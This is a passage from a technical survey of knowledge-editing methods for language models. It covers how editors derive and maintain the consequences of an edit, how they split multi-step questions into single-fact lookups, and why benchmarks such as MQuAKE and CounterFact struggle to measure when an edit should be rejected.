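Logical generalization improved far more than composition, probably because the templates derive the kind of fact that logical generalization tests. MEMIT's success rate on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to MEMIT's difficulty with several edits to the same subject, and the variant MEMIT-Merge reached 98.2%.

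They also repeated the test on questions whose background facts the model already had. MEMIT-Merge alone still scored only 19.5% on logical generalization, so missing background facts don't explain the low scores. Adding ChainEdit raised the score to 71.0%. But when ChainEdit was added to plain fine-tuning, relation specificity on the same questions fell from 69.3% to 47.5%, so the derived edits can do considerable damage to other facts about the subject.

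In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) present DCT, a method that uses no explicit rules. It prompts the model to generate statements that follow from an edit, discards those inconsistent with it, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. In one version, the model first generates related facts and then combines them with the edit. For Edit 1, it might generate "Lisbon is in Portugal" and then "Ada lives in Portugal".

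On MQuAKE with Llama-2-7B, this version answered 41.7% of the questions correctly after 10 edits, compared with 0.7% for fine-tuning on the edits alone. After 1,000 edits, the scores were 12.3% and 4.1%. Another test used facts about celebrities' parents and asked reversed questions, which name the parent and ask for the child. The model answered 2.2% of these correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after DCT.

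DCT generates only one layer of implications, so it might produce "The founder of Larch Labs lives in Lisbon" without deriving from it that the founder lives in Portugal. Akyürek and colleagues mention adding more layers as a possible extension.

The sentences that ChainEdit and DCT derive are ordinary text, so an editor could store them for a gate instead of training on them. The published experiments test only weight changes.

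### Unreliable rules

Cheng and colleagues selected the 17 rules behind RKE-EVAL by hand, but several are only rules of thumb. One infers nationality from the country of birth, and another infers native language from the official language of the country of nationality. Suppose an edit corrects Ada's birthplace to Porto. An editor that applied the two rules in turn would add that she is Portuguese and that her native language is Portuguese, though neither follows from the edit. RKE-EVAL can't detect such errors because it uses the same rules to determine the correct answers.

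A wrong guess at query time affects only one answer. RULE-KE stores derived facts in the same form as requested edits, so the gate will apply a wrong derived fact whenever it matches a query, even if the unedited model would have answered correctly. An editor could reduce the harm by labeling derived facts and letting any requested edit override them.

Better filters help somewhat. In ChainEdit, Dong and colleagues compared rules chosen by frequency alone with a similar number of rules that were also filtered by the language model. The model's filtering raised logical generalization from 53.0% to 60.0% with MEMIT-Merge, but only from 63.0% to 63.3% with LoRA. It also keeps rules that are only "Usually True", so the edits can include cases where those rules fail.

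DCT gives clearer evidence that unfiltered derivations can lower accuracy. On CREAK, a set of claims to label true or false, training on model-written claims related to the test gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions of those claims lowered it to 80.3%. When the model first checked whether each addition followed from or contradicted the original claim, it rejected about half of the material, and accuracy rose to 85.5%.

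Filtering can't help when a rule allows two outcomes, as with the parents of Ada and Tom after Edit 4. ChainEdit has a template for each outcome and leaves the choice to the user or another system.

### How many entries one edit needs

Counts from RippleEdits give a rough idea of how large the store could become. In its recent subset, the new object of an edit has 192.4 Wikidata facts on average, and each could produce an entry about the edited subject, such as the mayor or the population of the city where Ada lives. In the popular subset, the edited subject has 115.2 facts on average. Those that point to the subject could each produce an entry like the one about the founder, but Cohen and colleagues don't count them separately, so 115.2 is a high estimate of the number of such entries.

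An edit with both a subject and an object of this size would need about 308 entries, including the edit itself. The two averages come from different subsets, so this total describes a heavily connected edit. Using the recent subset's average of 31.7 facts per subject instead gives a total of about 225.

A second hop multiplies these numbers. For example, "The founder of Larch Labs lives in Portugal" combines a fact that leads to Ada with a fact about Lisbon, and every such pair could produce an entry.

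| Entries | Calculation | Number per edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edit, or the edit and one other fact | 1 + 115.2 + 192.4 | About 308 |
| One fact on the subject's side and one on the object's | 115.2 × 192.4 | About 22,200 |
| Two facts on the object's side, the second about an obscure entity (13.3 facts) | 192.4 × 13.3 | About 2,600 |
| Two facts on the object's side, the second about an entity like the object | 192.4 × 192.4 | About 37,000 |

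Storing a copy of every entry under each alias would multiply the total further, but an editor can avoid this by converting aliases to a standard name before searching.

Disk space is a manageable problem. If each entry has a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, the 22,200 entries for one edit take up about 68 megabytes, and 1,000 such edits take up about 68 gigabytes. False matches are likely to be a bigger problem. RULE-KE added only about three entries per edit, and even that may have hurt retrieval slightly.

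Most of the possible entries would also never match a real question, so an editor can cover only the relations that people ask about. With the 54 relations in RippleEdits, the average recent edit has about 21 queries in the four categories where answers should change. Limiting the relations doesn't prevent all growth, though, and Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the rule set expands.

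### When a derived entry becomes false

Suppose the editor has stored all the entries for Edit 1, and then Edit 2 makes Tom the founder of Larch Labs. The stored entry "The founder of Larch Labs lives in Lisbon" is now false, but it still matches a question about the founder's city better than either edit does.

Overwriting solves the problem if the editor can derive a replacement. Tom lives in Oslo, so Edit 2 produces the entry "The founder of Larch Labs lives in Oslo", which can replace the old one. But if nobody knows where Tom lives, the old entry stays. Similarly, if Edit 1 turns out to be a mistake, deleting it leaves seven derived entries in the store.

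Li and colleagues' ERASE system instead reviews old entries whenever new text arrives. It stores facts as sentences, each with a history of when it was true or false. Given a new document, it retrieves the most similar stored facts, and a language model decides whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unchanged or makes it false. The model then tries to rewrite the false ones. For example, if Mary takes a job at Amazon and the store includes the fact that Quinn works there, the model can rewrite "Mary is coworkers with Bob" as "Mary is coworkers with Quinn". Finally, ERASE adds the document's own facts. At query time, it retrieves facts by similarity and puts them in the prompt, so its revisions affect what a gate can find.

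Li and colleagues compared ERASE with a store that only adds facts. They used simulated conversations in which people change jobs, marry or take up hobbies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions whose answers had changed at least twice.

| Conversations | Model | Facts only added | ERASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequence stated | Mixtral-8x7B | 52.7 | 57.9 |
| Every consequence stated | Llama-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.2 |
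| Only the change itself stated | Mixtral-8x7B | 30.2 | 27.2 |
| Only the change itself stated | Llama-3-8B | 32.1 | 31.7 |

ERASE helped when the conversation stated the consequences, but not when the system had to infer them. Li and colleagues found that retrieval often missed some of the facts that needed updating, and that the models struggled to reason about the ones it found. They also warn that mistaken rewrites could accumulate as the store grows.

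The retrieval failures are a form of the scope problem in which the task is to identify the stored facts an edit affects, rather than the queries. Suppose Ada Venn lives in Lisbon and an edit moves Lisbon to Spain. The entry "Ada Venn lives in Portugal" is now false, but it mentions neither Lisbon nor Spain, so a similarity search may well miss it.

### Recording what each entry rests on

An editor can find that entry reliably if it has recorded that the entry depends on Lisbon being in Portugal. Artificial intelligence researchers developed this idea in truth maintenance systems, programs that store the reasons for each conclusion. *PACMI* (2026) describes two main designs. Jon Doyle's 1979 system gives each conclusion a justification and withdraws the conclusion when its justification loses support. Johan de Kleer's 1986 system labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support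 it.

In de Kleer's design, the label on "The founder of Larch Labs lives in Lisbon" contains Edit 1 and the fact that Ada founded the company. Edit 2 removes that fact from the accepted assumptions, so the conclusion no longer holds. If somebody later withdraws Edit 2, that fact is accepted again and the conclusion holds without having to be derived again.

Some entries have more than one source of support. For example, a population register might independently list Ada as living in Portugal, so that entry should remain if Edit 1 is deleted. The record therefore has to distinguish facts that support an entry only in combination from facts that are each sufficient alone. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that provenance semirings, a way of tracking where database results come from, make this distinction.

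Entries can also support each other in a circle. If the alias rule works in both directions, "Ada lives in Lisbon" supports "Mira Holt lives in Lisbon" and vice versa. After someone deletes Edit 1, the two entries still support each other. A sound system keeps an entry only if its support eventually leads back to something other than the entry itself.

The same task arises in databases when the data behind a query's stored results, called a materialized view, changes. Incremental view maintenance updates only the results that depend on the change. For simple views, the database can count the ways to derive each result and delete the result when its count reaches zero.

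An editor can postpone some of this work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes Adapton, a system that marks dependent results as out of date and recomputes them only when someone asks for them. This would suit an edit with thousands of consequences, because the editor could flag them all immediately and recompute only the few needed to answer queries.

Dependency records can't flag an entry that doesn't exist yet, so when Edit 3 makes Ada the founder of Fir Labs, the editor has to run its rules again to derive where that founder lives. To keep the stored entries fully up to date, the editor must both withdraw outdated entries and derive new ones after each edit.

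None of the four methods keeps such records. RULE-KE stores a derived fact with an empty placeholder for the old object and no link to its premises. ERASE stores when a fact was true but not why. ChainEdit and DCT write their conclusions into the weights, so there is no separate entry to delete.

The closest working examples are recent memory systems for agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks and keep notes. *PACMI* applies truth maintenance to such notes, but in its benchmark, people or programs annotate the dependency links in advance. Inferring the links from raw text remains future work. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a checker that follows recorded links from a withdrawn premise to everything that depends on it and leaves other claims alone.

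In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent records the reasons for each of its verdicts. In the main test, this method was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls. The result holds only to the extent that the agent records its reasons.

Recording all of these dependencies is hard when a language model derives the entries. A simple approach is to log which stored notes the model read, but *MemShift* (2026) finds that this log only approximates the true dependencies. For example, a model might read Edit 1, remember from training that Ada founded Larch Labs, and write the entry about the founder. The log would list only Edit 1, so Edit 2 wouldn't cause the entry to be withdrawn. Explicit rules avoid this gap because they list every premise, as long as the editor also stores each answer it gets from the model, such as "Lisbon is in Portugal",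 as a premise that a later edit can replace.

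## Splitting the query into single-fact lookups

Derived entries go out of date because each one combines an edit with other facts. An editor can avoid derived entries by storing only the requested edits and splitting each query into single-fact questions. The gate then runs on each question in turn.

### MQuAKE and MeLLo

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of questions that need several facts, and MeLLo, an editor that splits them into single-fact lookups. Each question follows a chain of two to four Wikidata facts, where the object of one fact is the subject of the next. In the main dataset, MQuAKE-CF, a program replaces up to four facts in the chain with false ones and keeps the case only if the final answer changes. A smaller dataset, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes between the 2021 and 2023 versions of Wikidata.

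In one case, the question is which city has the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. Before the edits, the answer is Emeryville, where the film studio Pixar is based. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The answer is then Beijing, but finding it also requires an unedited fact, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

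Editing methods that change weights did badly on these questions. After MEMIT edited GPT-J, the model recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-step questions correctly. Before any edits, it had answered 40.5% of them correctly.

MeLLo leaves the model unchanged and stores each edit as a sentence. It answers a question in a loop:

1. The model writes the next subquestion.
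2. The model answers it from its own knowledge, which gives a tentative answer.
3. A retriever finds the stored edit whose embedding is closest to the subquestion.
4. The model checks whether this edit contradicts the tentative answer. If it does, the edit's answer replaces the tentative one. Otherwise, the tentative answer stands.
5. The model uses the result to write the next subquestion or to give the final answer.

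Step 4 decides whether an edit applies by checking whether it contradicts the model's old answer. Because retrieval always returns an edit, this step has to reject many of them. In one of the paper's examples, the subquestion asks for Ivanka Trump's spouse, but the nearest edit is about David Cameron's marriage.

### The founder's country, step by step

Suppose the store contains only Edit 1 and someone asks, "In which country does the founder of Larch Labs live?" The loop could proceed as follows.

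| Subquestion | Tentative answer | Nearest edit | Contradiction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who founded Larch Labs?" | Ada Venn | Ada lives in Lisbon | No | Ada Venn |
| "In which city does Ada Venn live?" | Oslo | Ada lives in Lisbon | Yes | Lisbon |
| "In which country is Lisbon?" | Portugal | Ada lives in Lisbon | No | Portugal |

The first subquestion handles the composition through the subject by turning "the founder of Larch Labs" into Ada's name. The third handles the composition through the object by asking for a fact about Lisbon. Edit 1 has to match only the second subquestion, which has the same wording as the edit's prompt. A gate that recognizes paraphrases is therefore enough for both kinds of composition, as long as it also rejects Edit 1 for the other two subquestions.

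The loop also handles the cases that no pairwise gate could get right from the whole question. With Edit 2 in the store, the first lookup returns Tom, and the next is for Tom's home, which Edit 1 doesn't affect. With Edit 3 in the store, the first lookup for a question about the founder of Fir Labs returns Ada, and the next returns her move. The gate can apply the same test to Edit 1 each time because the subquestion already contains the right name. The name also lets the search find Ada's move among 200 others.

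Splitting the query also makes the answer step easier. Each lookup that matches an edit needs only that edit's object, so even an editor that can only repeat the object can contribute to the answer "Portugal".

### Early results and PokeMQA

MeLLo's scores from 2023 are dated, but they show that the loop can fail when it searches for edits. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo answered 52.1% of the MQuAKE-CF cases correctly when the store held the edits for a single case, and 30.9% when it held the edits for all 3,000 test cases. The share of cases in which the search found every necessary edit fell from 88.1% to 59.7%. Even with at most four edits to choose from, the search missed at least one in about 12% of cases, presumably because none of the subquestions was about it.

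Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *PokeMQA* that one prompt gives the model too many tasks. Their editor leaves the splitting to the language model but uses a separate classifier as the gate. They define an edit's scope as rewordings of its single-fact question and explicitly exclude the multi-step question. This narrow definition fails for whole queries, but it is adequate here because the loop combines the single-fact answers.

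PokeMQA's gate uses both of SERAC's designs in sequence. A first classifier with separate embeddings quickly discards most edits, and a second with cross-attention scores the rest. Gu and colleagues used two measures to choose the classifiers. Success rate is the share of questions for which the right edit scores highest, and block rate is the share for which every wrong edit scores below 0.5. Training draws the wrong edits at random from the same batch, so near misses such as Ada Penn are probably rare.

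They also checked whether every intermediate answer was right. The table gives percentages for GPT-3.5 on MQuAKE-CF.

| Editor | Edits for one case: final answer right | Edits for one case: every step right | All edits: final answer right | All edits: every step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 57.4 | 28.8 | 35.3 | 25.3 |
| PokeMQA | 67.3 | 56.4 | 45.9 | 39.8 |

Removing the second classifier lowered the share of fully correct chains to 33.8% when the store held all the edits, but hardly changed it when the store held only the edits for one case. Comparing the texts directly therefore matters more as the store grows.

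A correct final answer doesn't show that an editor got the intermediate steps right. On MQuAKE-T with Llama-2-7B and one edit at a time, MeLLo got 97.7% of the final answers right but every step right in only 0.21% of cases. Gu and colleagues found that it mostly used shortcuts. The scoring is also lenient, because a case counts as correct if the editor correctly answers any one of three phrasings of its question. An editor with an independent 30% chance of answering each phrasing correctly would score about 66%.

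Some expected answers in the original test set were also wrong when all edits were in the store together. The benchmark derived each case's expected answer from that case's own edits, although edits from other cases could change it. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts 998 conflicts in the 3,000 cases. An editor that applied every edit correctly could therefore fail up to a third of the test. This is the mistake behind the union rule. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in 2024, so their current MeLLo scores differ from those in the table.

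### Hops that no edit affects

An edit usually changes only one fact in a chain, so the system still needs a source for the others. Singh encountered this problem in 2026 when testing INLAY on MQuAKE-CF. The first version of the loop answered 5.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.5% for a single lookup on the whole question. In every failure that Singh sampled, the loop had produced no answer.

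The loop originally required a stored edit for every hop, so the chain ended when the gate found none. For the question about the founder's country, it would have stopped at "Who founded Larch Labs?", which no edit answers. Singh changed the loop so that the model answers such hops from its own knowledge and the chain continues. Accuracy on the same sample rose to 47.5%. The three percentages could come from a sample as small as 40 questions, but Singh reports that the gain held at two model sizes.

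In 277 of the 354 groups of questions (78%), the chain had two or three hops and exactly one edited fact. In such a chain, a gate should accept an edit at one hop and reject the nearest edit at every other hop, which is half the hops in a two-hop chain and two thirds in a three-hop chain. Singh's oracle test showed no gain from rejecting edits for whole questions in these benchmarks, but within a chain a wrong match can make the final answer wrong. For example, if the gate accepted Edit 1 for "Who founded Larch Labs?", the answer would be Lisbon, and the next subquestion would be about where Lisbon lives.

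### How errors accumulate

Suppose an editor gets each hop right with probability $p$, and errors at different hops are independent. The probability that it gets all $n$ hops right is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ hops right}) = p^n.$$

| Accuracy per hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

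Getting 90% of four-hop chains right takes an accuracy of 97.4% per hop.

Accuracy can differ between edited hops, where the gate has to find the edit, and unedited hops, where the gate has to reject every edit and the model has to recall the fact. If these accuracies are $r$ and $s$ respectively, an $n$-hop chain with one edited hop succeeds with probability $r s^{n-1}$. When $r$ is 0.95 and $s$ is 0.8, a three-hop chain succeeds 61% of the time. Raising $r$ to 1 increases this only to 64%, whereas raising $s$ to 0.95 increases it to 86%. For most MQuAKE chains, an editor may therefore gain more from avoiding false matches than from finding a few more paraphrases.

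The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every hop and that an error at one hop makes no other error more likely. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested MeLLo and PokeMQA with DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. The predictions below derive $p$ from each method's two-hop score, which gives about 0.90 for MeLLo and about 0.92 for PokeMQA.

| Editor | 2 hops, measured | 3 hops, predicted | 3 hops, measured | 4 hops, predicted | 4 hops, measured |
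|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 80.9% | 72.8% | 40.3% | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| PokeMQA | 84.1% | 77.1% | 61.4% | 70.7% | 16.0% |

Accuracy fell much faster than it would have if errors at each hop were independent. Longer questions may be harder to split, which would lower accuracy at every hop. Wu and colleagues also limited MeLLo to four rounds of retrieval, so one wasted subquestion would leave a four-hop question unfinished.

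Errors can also be harmless. If the loop placed Ada in Porto instead of Lisbon, the next step would still return Portugal. The formula can therefore underestimate the chance of a right final answer, because it gives the chance that every step is right. Questions with longer chains aren't always harder. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, before any edits, GPT-J with step-by-step prompting answered 52.4% of the four-hop questions and 39.5% of the two-hop ones.

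### Methods from 2025 and 2026

A loop can miss an edit when it splits the question in the wrong places, a failure Liu and colleagues call edit skipping. Suppose the second subquestion were "In which country does Ada Venn live?" The model would answer "Norway", and the search would probably find Edit 1. But the edit mentions only Lisbon, so the gate would have to infer the country to detect the contradiction. In one of the paper's examples, the edit changes the US president and the subquestion asks for the First Lady. In another, the edit places Los Angeles in Asia, but PokeMQA's subquestion asks which state the city is in, and the model doesn't use the edit.

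The editor IRAKE searches the store before splitting the question. It retrieves the three edits most similar to the whole question and has the model choose the most useful one, if any. IRAKE then gives the model the question that this edit answers, without the answer, as a guide for writing its own subquestion. For Edit 1, the guide would be "In which city does Ada Venn live?" If the guided subquestions lead to no edit, IRAKE tries splitting the question without a guide.

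Liu and colleagues tested IRAKE on the 2,002 cases that remain after removing the conflicts. With Llama-3-8B and all edits in the store, it answered 55.2% correctly, compared with 36.8% for PokeMQA and 14.3% for MeLLo. Without the guidance from stored edits, IRAKE's score fell to 42.1%. But the guidance depends on a search with the whole question, and the founder query contains no name from Edit 1. IRAKE repeats the search at later steps with a rewritten question, which would contain Ada's name.

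Reason-KE++, an editor proposed by Wu and colleagues, splits the query in one pass. The prompt already contains the edits, and the model restates the relevant ones, lists the subquestions and answers them in order. Training starts with 718 worked examples and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the number of subquestions, their wording, the answer to each and the final answer.

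To test how well the model ignores irrelevant edits, Wu and colleagues added zero, one or two similar but irrelevant edits for each edit the question needed. Reason-KE++ with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 95.5% accuracy across all chain lengths and numbers of irrelevant edits. On four-hop questions, its accuracy fell from 98.8% with no irrelevant edits to 88.0% with two per needed edit.

The prompt in this test always contains every edit the question needs, so the model doesn't have to search for them, and the 95.5% isn't comparable with IRAKE's 55.2%. In 1,852 of the 3,000 cases, the prompt also contains the final answer, as the new object of one of the edits. With the largest number of irrelevant edits in the prompt, Reason-KE++ scored 98.3% on these cases and 93.4% on the whole set, which implies a score of about 85% on the cases where no edit contained the answer.

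When rewarded only for the final answer, the model scored well but reasoned poorly. It gave the right final answer 94.7% of the time but wrote the right number of subquestions only 19.0% of the time. Training with all the rewards raised subquestion-count accuracy to 94.9% and final-answer accuracy by less than one point.

Some work from 2026 still splits questions, such as *HyperPatch* (2026), which uses GPT-4o-mini for this step. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead search once with the whole question, then have a trained model reason step by step from the retrieved edit. They report a "neighborhood success" of about 92% on MQuAKE, but their training data included 2,000 MQuAKE cases. Searching only once also reintroduces the original difficulty with the founder query.

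### What splitting misses

Splitting helps only if it produces a subquestion about the edited fact. After Edit 4 makes Tom Ada's brother, "Who is Tom Berg's sibling?" is already a single-fact question, so there is nothing to split, and the gate still needs the symmetry rule. If people vote where they live, Edit 1 changes the answer to "In which city does Ada vote?", but the loop finds this change only if the model generates the subquestion of where she lives. An editor that derives consequences when it stores an edit can cover both cases with explicit rules.

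Splitting a query can also fail when the query uses an alias the model doesn't know. "In which city does Mira Holt live?" is a single-fact question, and it gives a model that has never learned the pen name no cue to look up who Mira Holt is. PokeMQA looks up the main entity of each question in Wikidata, but only to add a basic description, such as that Messi is a human. The same lookup could replace an alias with the standard name if Wikidata lists the alias.

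Questions about sets don't fit a loop that carries one answer from each step to the next. "How many founders live in Oslo?" requires a list of founders and a separate lookup for each, which is manageable for two companies but not for every company. MeLLo's contradiction check can also fail when a relation takes several objects. Asked for Ada's sibling, the model might answer "Nora Venn" and then retrieve an edit that names Tom. Both are correct, but a check that assumes only one sibling would treat them as a contradiction and drop Nora. MQuAKE can't measure these failures because each of its questions follows one chain to one answer.

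Long answers can include an edited fact that nobody asked about. Someone who requests a short biography of Ada hasn't asked where she lives, but the model may well write that she lives in Oslo. An editor could draft the biography first, turn each claim into a question and run the gate on every question, which would take thirty lookups for thirty claims.

### The cost of extra model calls

MeLLo searches the store after each tentative answer, so a question with $n$ hops takes $n$ searches and at least $n + 1$ calls to the language model. The question about the founder's country would need three searches and at least four calls, while an editor that matches the whole query would need one of each. Liu and colleagues measured this overhead in tests with Llama-3-8B.

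| Editor | Seconds per case | Prompt length in tokens | Correct with all edits in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| PokeMQA | 5.4 | 589 | 36.8% |
| MeLLo | 7.2 | 756 | 14.3% |
| IRAKE | 14.6 | 1,859 | 55.2% |

IRAKE takes almost three times as long as PokeMQA and answers one and a half times as many questions. The extra time is probably worthwhile for occasional research questions, but less so for a chat service where most questions have nothing to do with any edit. A single-pass method like Reason-KE++ avoids the repeated calls but still needs a way to choose which edits go into the prompt.

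The editor also can't split only the queries that need it, because a search with the founder query may not show that Edit 1 matters. The editor may therefore have to split every multi-step question, including those that no edit affects. This can harm locality even if the gate makes no mistakes, since a model may answer differently when it works in steps. To prevent this, an editor can discard the chain if the gate never fires and return the unedited model's direct answer, which takes one more call.

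## Whether current benchmarks can tell a good gate from a bad one

A gate has to accept edits that apply to a query and reject edits that don't. In an August 2026 preprint, Singh argues that current knowledge-editing benchmarks can't measure rejection. The evidence is a comparison of a simple fixed rule with an oracle that always makes the best available decision.

### The oracle test

Singh took 1,689 queries from CounterFact, MQuAKE-CF and WikiUpdate. The edits came as clean triples, paragraphs of text, and facts extracted from text. For each query, Singh ran every action INLAY could take. It could recite the stored object, have the model reason over the retrieved text, or abstain and leave the query to the unedited model.

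The oracle picks a correct action whenever there is one. The fixed rule recites the object if the form of the edit allows it and otherwise reasons over the text, so it never abstains. The two scored the same in every cell of this table.

| Dataset | Queries per form | Triples | Paragraphs | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 250 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.840 |
| WikiUpdate | 250 | 0.996 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
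| MQuAKE-CF | 63 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.857 |

Over all queries, both scored 0.7874. Abstaining gave a correct answer on only 19 queries, and another action also worked on each of those.

This happens because the expected answer to every query reflects an edit that is in the store. If the store holds Edit 1 and the query is where Ada lives, the expected answer is "Lisbon". Abstaining gives "Oslo", which is wrong. A gate that always fires therefore loses no accuracy by doing so on these queries.

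This can make a gate look better for the wrong reason. On MQuAKE-CF, INLAY's gate had lowered accuracy by up to 15.9 points. Singh trained a component to estimate when retrieval was reliable, which raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the three cells. The fixed rule did just as well without training. The trained component helped by stopping the gate from rejecting edits, and every rejection on these queries was a mistake.

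The oracle chooses among actions but not among stored edits. Retrieval returned the wrong edit for some WikiUpdate queries, and a gate that found the right one might have outperformed both the oracle and the fixed rule. The result therefore applies only to the decision whether to fire, and does not show how well these datasets test the choice of edit.

The MQuAKE-CF cells are also small. Even with no gains in 63 independent queries, the true rate of gains could be as high as about 5%. A larger sample would probably give a similar result, though, because the result comes from how the benchmark chooses its queries.

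### Removing the matching edit

Singh removed the matching edit from the store for a random half of the sample to create queries that no stored edit should affect. For example, a query might ask where Ada lives when the store holds only Tom's move to Madrid. Retrieval still returns Tom's edit, and a gate that always fires produces the answer "Madrid".

The oracle now beat the fixed rule by 0.0420 overall. The gap was 0.0785 where Singh had removed the edit and 0.0025 where it remained. Abstaining was the only correct action on 52 queries, up from none.

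That number is small, given that abstaining was right for about half of the 1,689 queries. One possible reason is that abstaining gives a correct answer only if the model already knows the original fact. A test that scores only the answers can therefore hide correct decisions by the gate.

As Singh acknowledges, these negatives are artificial. Deleting an edit doesn't show which unrelated questions people would ask or how closely those questions would resemble the stored edits. The experiment supports the explanation for the tie, but 0.0420 is not an estimate of how much a good gate would help in practice.

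### Propagation and preservation on RippleEdits

RippleEdits includes queries that an edit shouldn't affect. Singh compared several editors on 100 of its edits, using the same subjects for every editor, and scored propagation (answers that should change) separately from preservation (answers that should stay the same). One of the editors, WISE, routes queries to a side memory of edited weights and accumulated edits during the test, whereas the others handled one edit at a time.

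| Method | GPT-J: propagation | GPT-J: preservation | Qwen2.5-7B: propagation | Qwen2.5-7B: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.0258 | 0.1704 | 0.0425 | 0.3716 |
| Retrieval-augmented prompting | 0.4566 | 0.2761 | 0.4533 | 0.4076 |
| WISE | 0.4774 | 0.0725 | 0.0505 | 0.3254 |
| INLAY | 0.3126 | 0.0507 | 0.3458 | 0.1699 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.1704 | 0.0819 | 0.2060 | 0.0928 |
| ROME | 0.1655 | 0.0633 | 0.1646 | 0.1067 |

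Unedited GPT-J scored only 0.1704 on preservation, so the test evidently compares answers with a reference rather than with the model's earlier output. INLAY can change an answer only when its gate fires, so the drop from 0.1704 to INLAY's 0.0507 means the gate fired on at least 70% of the preservation queries that GPT-J had answered correctly. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives at least 54%.

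Questions about the same subject but a different relation expose this kind of error. "In which city was Ada Venn born?" contains Ada's name and much of the wording of Edit 1's prompt, so a gate that relies on overall similarity is likely to fire, and INLAY then outputs "Lisbon". With retrieval-augmented prompting, the retrieved text says that Ada lives in Lisbon, but the model can still answer the question about her birth. The higher preservation score of retrieval-augmented prompting may therefore come from an answer step that can disregard an irrelevant edit, even if its retrieval has no gate at all.

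A bug also affected INLAY's scores. The code that generated the answers skipped INLAY's check for whether a query concerns the stored relation and not just the stored subject. After Singh found and fixed the bug and reran INLAY, the combined score for propagation and preservation rose only from 0.2253 to 0.2283 with GPT-J and from 0.2871 to 0.2891 with Qwen2.5-7B. In a separate test, the relation check had reduced the rate of wrong firings from 97% to 67%, which is still far too high.

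The preprint's sole author tested only one text encoder and one model for checking matches. Other retrieval systems could change the scores in the table considerably. The choice of system matters less for the oracle result, which follows mainly from asking only about edited facts.

### Benchmarks that do contain negatives

CounterFact can measure some kinds of rejection, so the claim that current benchmarks can't is too broad. It includes neighborhood prompts about subjects that the edit shouldn't affect. The oracle test left these prompts out, but Singh's own full results include them. On GPT-J, INLAY scored 0.826 on these prompts and retrieval-augmented prompting scored 0.4608, whereas retrieval-augmented prompting scored higher for preservation on RippleEdits. So a gate that is good at rejecting questions about Tom can still be bad at rejecting questions about Ada's birthplace.

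Zhang and Huang found a similar reversal when they scored routers directly, without an answer step. The table shows how often each router selected no edit for queries that needed none.

| Router | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject name | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| Subject name and relation words | Not reported | 0.910 |
| Small trained network | 0.985 | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity | 0.490 | 0.900 |

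CounterFact's negatives concern other subjects, so checking for the edited subject's name is nearly enough to reject them. Many of zsRE's negatives share the edit's subject, and the same check rejects none of them. Ranking these routers on either dataset alone would therefore be misleading.

Even on one dataset, a combined score can hide the difference between a good gate and a bad one. On CounterFact, embedding similarity had the highest F1 score for matching queries with edits (0.889, compared with 0.826 for the trained network), but it attached an edit to about half of the queries that needed none. Zhang and Huang also built a harder CounterFact set that mixes distractors with similar wording, questions about other relations of the same subject, and prompts with several subjects. On that set, the subject router decided correctly 79% of the time and the trained network about 99%.

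SERAC's hard out-of-scope questions and claims are another counterexample, because they resemble the edit in meaning and SERAC's classifier made more errors on them than on random ones. The claim still holds for tests that ask only for post-edit answers, since they give a gate no credit for rejecting a query, however many questions they contain. This applies to MQuAKE as most papers use it, and to any CounterFact score that omits the neighborhood prompts.

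*Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) adds irrelevant edits to MQuAKE questions, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because every question still needs at least one edit.

### Wrong and missing labels in MQuAKE

Some of MQuAKE's labels also conflict with edits from other cases. In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the 998 affected cases and called the remaining set MQuAKE-2002. They also built a harder set of 429 four-step questions with an edit at every step. This set tests combining edits, but it has no steps where a gate should reject every edit.

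In a broader audit, *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that edits can make the expected answers for unedited cases wrong. When the store held the edits for only 100 of the 3,000 cases, 2,013 unedited cases (67% of the total) had a wrong expected answer. In one example, an edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, and an unedited case asks for the continent of his country of citizenship. The expected answer is still Asia, so an editor that correctly applies the edit and answers "North America" is marked wrong.

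In another 672 cases, all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain. In one case, the question should ask for the religion associated with Albert Mohler's employer, but it asks for Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer is out of scope for that question, but it is labeled as in scope.

These errors can hide about half of the difference between editors. Zhong, Lu and colleagues propose GWalk, which stores edits as triples and matches each step's subject and then its relation against them. With 1,000 edited cases on Vicuna-7B, correcting the dataset raised GWalk's score from 36.1% to 57.4%, but MeLLo's only from 14.4% to 14.6%.

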